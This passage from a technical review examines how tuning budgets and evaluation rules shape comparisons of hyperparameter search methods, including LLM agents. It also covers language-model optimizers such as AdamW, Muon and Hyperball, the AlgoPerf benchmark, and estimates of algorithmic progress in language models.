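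*AgentHPOBench* (Huai, Fan and colleagues, July 2026) compared methods on a broader set of 30 tasks from published machine learning projects. Each method was given the result of a starting configuration and then ran five trials, most with about a tenth of the original training budget. A score of 0 matches the starting configuration's result, and 1 matches the project's reference result. The main ranking uses only the fifth trial, but the appendix also gives scores for the best of the five.

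| Search method | Last trial | Best of five trials |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | −0.034 | 0.325 |
| TPE | −0.113 | 0.298 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.148 | 0.195 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.175 | 0.316 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.305 | 0.347 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.407 | 0.469 |

Huai and colleagues scored each method by its last trial to test whether agents hold on to their gains, which an agent can do by repeating its best configuration. Random search draws a new configuration every time, so its fifth and last trial is no better on average than its first and has only a one-in-five chance of being the best. The last-trial rule therefore measures the quality of a single random draw, whereas random search in practice returns the best of all its trials.

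Under the best-of-five rule, random search beats all six open-weight models that Huai and colleagues ran on their own machines, including Qwen3-32B. Its differences from TPE and GPT-5.5 are within the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still has a clear lead in the point estimates, but the researchers ran it only once. TPE has almost nothing to model after only five trials, so its score is weak evidence of how it would perform in longer searches. Choosing the best of several noisy scores also inflates the result, probably most for methods whose trials vary widely, such as random search.

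Rodrigues and colleagues showed that a comparison can also mislead when only one method starts from a default configuration. Their language-model advisor had 88.7% accuracy after one trial, against 83.7% for random search, but that trial used a fixed default that the program ran before consulting the language model. When they gave random search the same default, the advisor led by 0.20 percentage points after two trials and trailed by 0.37 after twelve. On test data, the advisor's final choices were no better than the default. Most of the data sets left little to gain from tuning, but on a vehicle classification data set, random search reached 82.4% while the advisor stayed at 73.3%.

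*Prior or Feedback?* (Chan and Mora Jimenez, October 2026) reports the most favorable result for a language model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose settings for fine-tuning a network that predicts solutions to differential equations, without a default configuration to help it. With 20 trials per search, DeepSeek beat random search in all 36 comparisons and TPE in 35. In one of the hardest cases, the median error was 0.020 for DeepSeek, 0.052 for TPE and 0.070 for random search. TPE was still improving at the end of several searches, so a larger tuning budget might have narrowed the gap.

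The language model's knowledge helped it start well. Its median first proposal, made before it saw any scores, beat 91.7% of random configurations. But a proposal that good would beat the best of 20 random draws only about 18% of the time, so later improvements must have contributed to the 36 wins. Chan and Mora Jimenez also shuffled the scores among past trials and found that the next proposal changed in every search they tested, which suggests the model was using the scores.

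DeepSeek-V4-Pro had scored slightly below random search in AgentHPOBench's best-of-five comparison. Chan and Mora Jimenez used different tasks and budgets. They also set the model to its maximum reasoning effort and, for each trial, ran the most central of three proposals. A language model's result on one set of tasks is therefore a poor guide to how it will perform under other conditions.

Other recent tests also disagree with each other. *Frontier LLMs are effective batch optimizers* (2026) compared newer models, including Claude Opus 5, with a Gaussian process and random search and, judging by its title, found them effective. But in *General-Purpose Decision Models for AI Configuration Tuning* (November 2026), FLASH, a conventional tree-guided method, ranked first on six of eight tasks, ahead of a DeepSeek model.

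Agents that can change more than hyperparameters may get most of their advantage from those other changes. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automating ML for Science*, had Claude Opus 4.6 improve published scientific models for 12 hours on eight GPUs. On six benchmarks, they repeated the experiment but let the agent only tune existing hyperparameters, using random search or TPE. Tuning alone achieved a little under half of the unrestricted agent's average gain on two benchmarks, one in genomics and one in dark-matter detection. On three others it achieved about a tenth, because the larger gains came from changes such as a new loss function or a different network. The sixth benchmark improved by less than 1% either way.

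This difference may be partly due to how well the original researchers had tuned their models. Tuning recovered nearly half the gain on the two benchmarks where they had used fixed hyperparameters, and about a tenth on the three where they had already run a hyperparameter search.

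## How tuning budgets affect claims of algorithmic progress

Random search makes it possible to calculate how much of a method's score comes from the number of trials behind it. Suppose two methods are equally good, and a random trial of either gives a score that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 70 and 80. The best of n trials is below a score s with probability ((s − 70)/10)^n, and its average is

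70 + 10n/(n + 1)

Suppose a new method and a baseline both score uniformly between 70 and 80 across random hyperparameter settings. If researchers give the new method 49 trials and the baseline 4, the expected best scores are 79.8 and 78.0, and the 1.8-point gain comes entirely from tuning. Unequal budgets can also hide real progress. If the new method instead scores between 71 and 81 but gets only 4 trials, its expected best is 79.0, which is below the baseline's 79.8 with 49 trials. False gains are probably more common than hidden ones, since researchers know their own method best and have a reason to keep improving its score.

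### The expected best score at every budget

Reporting only each method's best score leaves out the number of trials it took. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed reporting the expected best score at every budget, up to the number of trials actually run. A single random search is enough for the whole curve. If its B validation scores, sorted from lowest to highest, are v(1) to v(B), the estimate for a budget of n trials is

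Σ v(i) · [(i/B)^n − ((i − 1)/B)^n], for i = 1, …, B

The term in brackets is the probability that v(i) is the highest of n scores drawn at random with replacement from the list. The curve has the same purpose as the 2012 efficiency curve but doesn't require splitting the search into short ones.

Dodge and colleagues ran 50 random trials each of logistic regression and a convolutional neural network on classifying film reviews into five grades of sentiment. Logistic regression had higher expected accuracy with up to about 10 trials, and the neural network did better with more. Another comparison measured the budget in training time. Simple word vectors were best below two hours, fixed features from a pretrained language model between about six hours and a day, and fine-tuning that language model at ten days. An earlier paper's recommendation to use the fixed features was right only for the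 middle range of budgets.

The formula assumes independent trials, so it suits random search but not adaptive search or tuning by hand. It is also biased, because it allows the same trial to be drawn twice. For three trials that score 70, 75 and 80, it puts the expected best of two at 77.2, while averaging the better score over the three possible pairs of different trials gives 78.3. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proved that the formula's estimate is too low on average for any budget above one trial, unless the scores never vary. Averaging over sets of different trials removes the bias. In a simulation based on two document classifiers, with 25 trials each, the bias reversed their ranking at budgets of 20 to 25.

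Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, replied that the unbiased estimate varies more from one search to the next. In their simulation, the original estimate had the smallest mean squared error. When they compared a neural network to a weaker linear classifier using 15 to 30 trials each, the unbiased estimate led to the wrong choice of model more often.

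That last test covered only budgets equal to the number of trials run. At such a budget there is only one way to choose that many different trials, so the unbiased estimate is the best score found. The result is therefore evidence against the usual practice of comparing best scores, but it doesn't settle which estimator is better at smaller budgets. With 100 trials, the curves look almost the same, so the choice of estimator matters little when the number of trials is much larger than the largest budget of interest.

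### Optimizers for language models

AdamW has long been the usual optimizer for training language models, and papers that introduce rivals often claim that the new optimizer is 1.4 to 2 times as fast. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) traced much of this advantage to poorly tuned baselines. Several of the papers had taken AdamW's settings from the recipe for GPT-3. Tuning the learning rate alone made that recipe up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters. A rival that is twice as fast as the original recipe may therefore be no faster than AdamW with a good learning rate.

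Wen and colleagues compared eleven optimizers, including AdamW, on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. They used 1 to 8 times the compute-optimal amount of data, which is about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. For each optimizer, they varied one hyperparameter at a time and kept any value that lowered the validation loss by more than 0.003, until no further change helped. They ran this full search for six combinations of model size and data. For six more, they retuned only the hyperparameters whose best values change with scale, and for the largest model they extrapolated the values from smaller models.

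They measured an optimizer's speed by how much data AdamW would need to match its final loss. No rival was more than 1.4 times as fast as tuned AdamW, and at 1.2 billion parameters the best were only about 1.1 times as fast. At that size, Muon, one of the fastest optimizers on small models, averaged 67.0% on downstream benchmarks, against AdamW's 67.2%. These ratios leave out differences in time per step. Muon and the other leading optimizers multiply gradients by matrices instead of scaling each weight's update separately. In a good implementation this adds less than 10% to the time per step, but even that could cancel most of a 1.1-fold gain.

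Giving every optimizer the same settings would also have been unfair, because the best weight decay was about 0.6 for an optimizer called Lion and about 0.1 for AdamW. A claim can be inflated even when the baseline has been tuned. The paper that introduced the Sophia optimizer claimed a twofold speedup and had tuned AdamW's learning rate, but its code did not fully shuffle the training data, which made the best learning rate for AdamW much lower than it would otherwise have been.

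Which optimizer looks better also depends on when in training researchers compare them. The learning rate usually falls toward zero late in training, and loss curves can cross several times as it does. A high learning rate means large steps, which add noise and keep the loss high. The noise fades as the rate falls, so a run that looked worse halfway through can finish ahead. Wen and colleagues also found that changing only the weight decay could make the loss fall faster at first and then level off too soon. They recommend comparing only fully trained models.

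Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, also tuned their optimizers carefully, training 2,900 models, but reached a different ranking. At 720 million parameters, AdEMAMix and MARS performed best, ahead of Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute the difference mostly to batch size, the amount of data used for each update. Semenov and colleagues did most of their tuning with small batches, whose gradients are noisy, and both of their top optimizers average out noise.

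This explanation is incomplete. Semenov and colleagues found that MARS did poorly with small batches and improved with larger ones, but at 720 million parameters they also used batches of a million tokens, well within the range that Wen and colleagues consider large. Tuning better explains the results at that size. Semenov and colleagues used learning rates of 0.001 to 0.002, partly carried over from smaller models, whereas Wen and colleagues found that rates of 0.004 to 0.008 worked best at a similar size. Wen and colleagues did not test AdEMAMix, so their results don't show whether it would beat a well-tuned Muon.

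Muon's shrinking advantage may also depend on how Muon is used. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang et al., June 2026) introduced Hyperball, which replaces weight decay. In networks with normalization layers, the direction of a weight matrix matters far more than its size, and an update of a given size turns a large matrix less than a small one. Weight decay limits the size of the matrix, which indirectly controls how fast it turns. Hyperball instead fixes the sizes of both the matrix and the update, so the learning rate controls the turning directly.

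At 1.2 billion parameters, AdamW would have needed 20 to 30% more data to match Muon with Hyperball, compared with about 10% more to match Muon with weight decay. The gain grew with the length of training. Hyperball starts slightly behind and overtakes as the learning rate falls, so a comparison partway through would have missed its advantage. Hyperball may also reduce the tuning needed, because the best learning rate changed by a factor of only about 1.4 across a wide range of network widths and depths, compared with 2 to 4 with weight decay.

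The evidence for Hyperball comes from the researchers who proposed it, and it is weaker where others had already tuned the baseline. On a public benchmark that counts the training steps needed to reach a fixed loss, Hyperball reduced AdamW's count from 5,625 to 4,875. A tuned version of Muon needed 3,325 steps with or without Hyperball, though its final loss was slightly lower with Hyperball. These runs are short, so they may understate a gain that grows with training length.

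### A contest with rules for tuning

AlgoPerf, a public benchmark for training algorithms, measures how long each entry takes to reach a target score on a range of tasks with fixed hardware. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) describes its two tuning rules. Under the external rule, entrants submit a search space along with their algorithm. The organizers draw five quasi-random trials from it for each task and count the fastest. Under the self-tuning rule, an entry gets no separate trials, and any tuning it does counts toward its training time. Both rules make the difficulty of tuning part of the result.

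In the first competition, Distributed Shampoo won under the external rule and was about 28% faster on average than the baseline, an AdamW variant called NAdamW. Schedule-Free AdamW won under the self-tuning rule and was about 8% faster on average than that rule's baseline. These averages are rough because they count a run that missed its target as finishing at the time limit. Scoring all 18 entries under these rules took about 49,000 hours on eight-GPU machines.

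The 2026 results cover 13 self-tuning entries on nine tasks. Schedule-Free AdamW came first again. The second-placed entry was nominally AdEMAMix, which adds a slow-moving average of past gradients to AdamW. But its settings phased in that average over 500,000 steps, and no task was expected to run for much more than 113,000, so it was in effect well-tuned AdamW. A version that did use the slow average finished twelfth.

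Muon's two entries, which scored 0.285 and 0.423, show how much settings can matter for a single algorithm. Kasimbeg and colleagues swapped the entries' settings and code separately and found that the settings accounted for roughly 60 to 80% of the difference in score, depending on the order of the changes. The rest came from faster code.

Kasimbeg and colleagues used an index to judge how sensitive four of the optimizers are to the learning rate, momentum and other hyperparameters. The index is the distance between the distribution of a hyperparameter's values in the best 10% of trials and its distribution in all trials, as a share of the range searched. The learning rate almost always had one of the two highest scores. Unlike a rank correlation, the index can detect sensitivity when the best values are in the middle of the range, but it still depends on where they are. If values are drawn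 uniformly, the index is 0.25 when all the best trials are exactly in the middle and 0.5 when they are all at one end.

The best learning rates often differed between tasks. For NAdamW, the top 5% of trials for two speech recognition networks had almost no learning rates in common, although both networks used the same data. To measure the effect of these differences, Kasimbeg and colleagues compared the best single configuration for all nine tasks with the best configuration for each task. A score of 1 means that an optimizer reached the target exactly at the time limit, and a higher score means that it reached the target sooner.

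| Optimizer | Hyperparameters searched | One configuration for all tasks | Best configuration for each task | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAdamW | 3 | 0.989 | 1.509 | 65.5% |
| DiLoCo | 4 | 0.786 | 1.279 | 61.4% |
| Muon | 5 | 0.927 | 1.973 | 47.0% |
| AdEMAMix | 7 | 0.583 | 1.403 | 41.5% |

Muon is clearly the fastest when tuned separately for each task, but NAdamW is slightly ahead when all tasks must share one configuration. With five or fewer tuning trials, DiLoCo, which adds an outer loop of momentum to AdamW, is the best choice. Only 1% of its configurations did badly across the tasks, compared with at least 70% for each of the other optimizers.

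### When a faster method is worth the tuning

A speedup measured on the final training run leaves out the cost of finding the settings. Let one full run with the old method cost 1 unit. A method that is 1.3 times as fast costs 1/1.3, or about 0.77 units, per run. If it needs 20 tuning runs where the old method needs 10, and all of them are full-size, the totals including the final run are

new: (20 + 1)/1.3 ≈ 16.2

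old: 10 + 1 = 11

If each tuning run costs only 1% of a full run, the totals become

new: (0.20 + 1)/1.3 ≈ 0.92

old: 0.10 + 1 = 1.10

The new method uses less compute overall when a tuning run takes less than about 4.3% of the compute of a full run. This is usually possible only if settings carry over from small models to large ones. Even with full-size tuning runs, the new method uses less compute overall if the same settings are used for at least 24 final runs.

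### Estimates of progress in language models

The same problem affects estimates of how fast training algorithms improve. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. The conference version gives a 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months. Extrapolating the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a total saving of about 22,000-fold.

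The estimate comes from a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size, its amount of training data and its publication date, fitted to about 180 models. The date term includes everything that improved over time for a given size and amount of data, including architectures, optimizers, data quality and tuning. If tuning improved over the period, the estimate overstates what new methods contributed. If developers instead tuned recent models less well because full-size runs had become too expensive to repeat, the estimate would understate that contribution. The estimate also counts only the compute for the final run, so if developers used more compute for tuning over the years, it overstates the savings in total compute.

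If the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight months, a twofold speedup from tuning one learning rate equals eight months of progress. A 22,000-fold saving is more than 14 halvings, so a single twofold error would make up only about 7% of it on a log scale. Poor tuning can therefore decide a comparison between two optimizers but have little effect on a ten-year trend, unless the early models were much further from their best settings.

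Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to identify the sources of the compute saving by experiment. On small models, the changes they tested gave a combined saving of only 7.9-fold over LSTMs, the recurrent networks common before transformers. Because some changes save more at larger scales, extrapolating to 2023 compute budgets let them account for a 3,360-fold saving. The switch from LSTMs to transformers contributed 352-fold, and a better balance between model size and data contributed another 3.7-fold.

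The second of these is arguably tuning, since developers choose the model size and the amount of data before training. The earlier rule for balancing them was wrong partly because the experiments behind it used a fixed warmup, the initial period in which the learning rate rises. Correcting the rule counted as algorithmic progress, even though the error came partly from one badly chosen hyperparameter.

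Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate equally for LSTMs and transformers, trying eight values at each of 11 model sizes, but kept most other settings fixed. They acknowledge that better settings could narrow the gap between the two architectures. The LSTMs are more likely to have been poorly tuned, because researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers and published little on scaling LSTMs. This would make the transformer's contribution look too large. The extrapolation is sensitive to such errors. If the difference between the two scaling exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total saving would be 485-fold or 35,860-fold, respectively.

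Equal tuning can also understate total progress, because it leaves out any savings that came from better tuning. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the remaining 6.5-fold gap to the 22,000-fold estimate could come from better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, or many small innovations. Better tuning could also contribute.

Newer estimates of the overall rate don't resolve this. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post from February 2026, lists three estimates with halving times of six to eight months, but their agreement doesn't show what caused the progress. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the training compute needed fell 16- to 60-fold per year for models from 2023 to 2025. That figure is based on the models that reached each capability level with the least training compute, and it includes improvements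 made after pretraining, so it covers more than the estimate by Ho and colleagues.

The nanoGPT speedrun offers more detailed evidence. Contributors compete to train a small language model to a fixed loss in the shortest time on eight GPUs, and each record is public. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach used Claude to sort the gains by type and found that architecture changes contributed most. But a new record can combine a new method with new settings, and after years of tuning for one small task, the gains probably overstate how much would carry over to other models. Still, some of the methods have spread. METR (2026) notes that developers have used Muon, one of the speedrun's contributions, to train much larger models such as Kimi K2.
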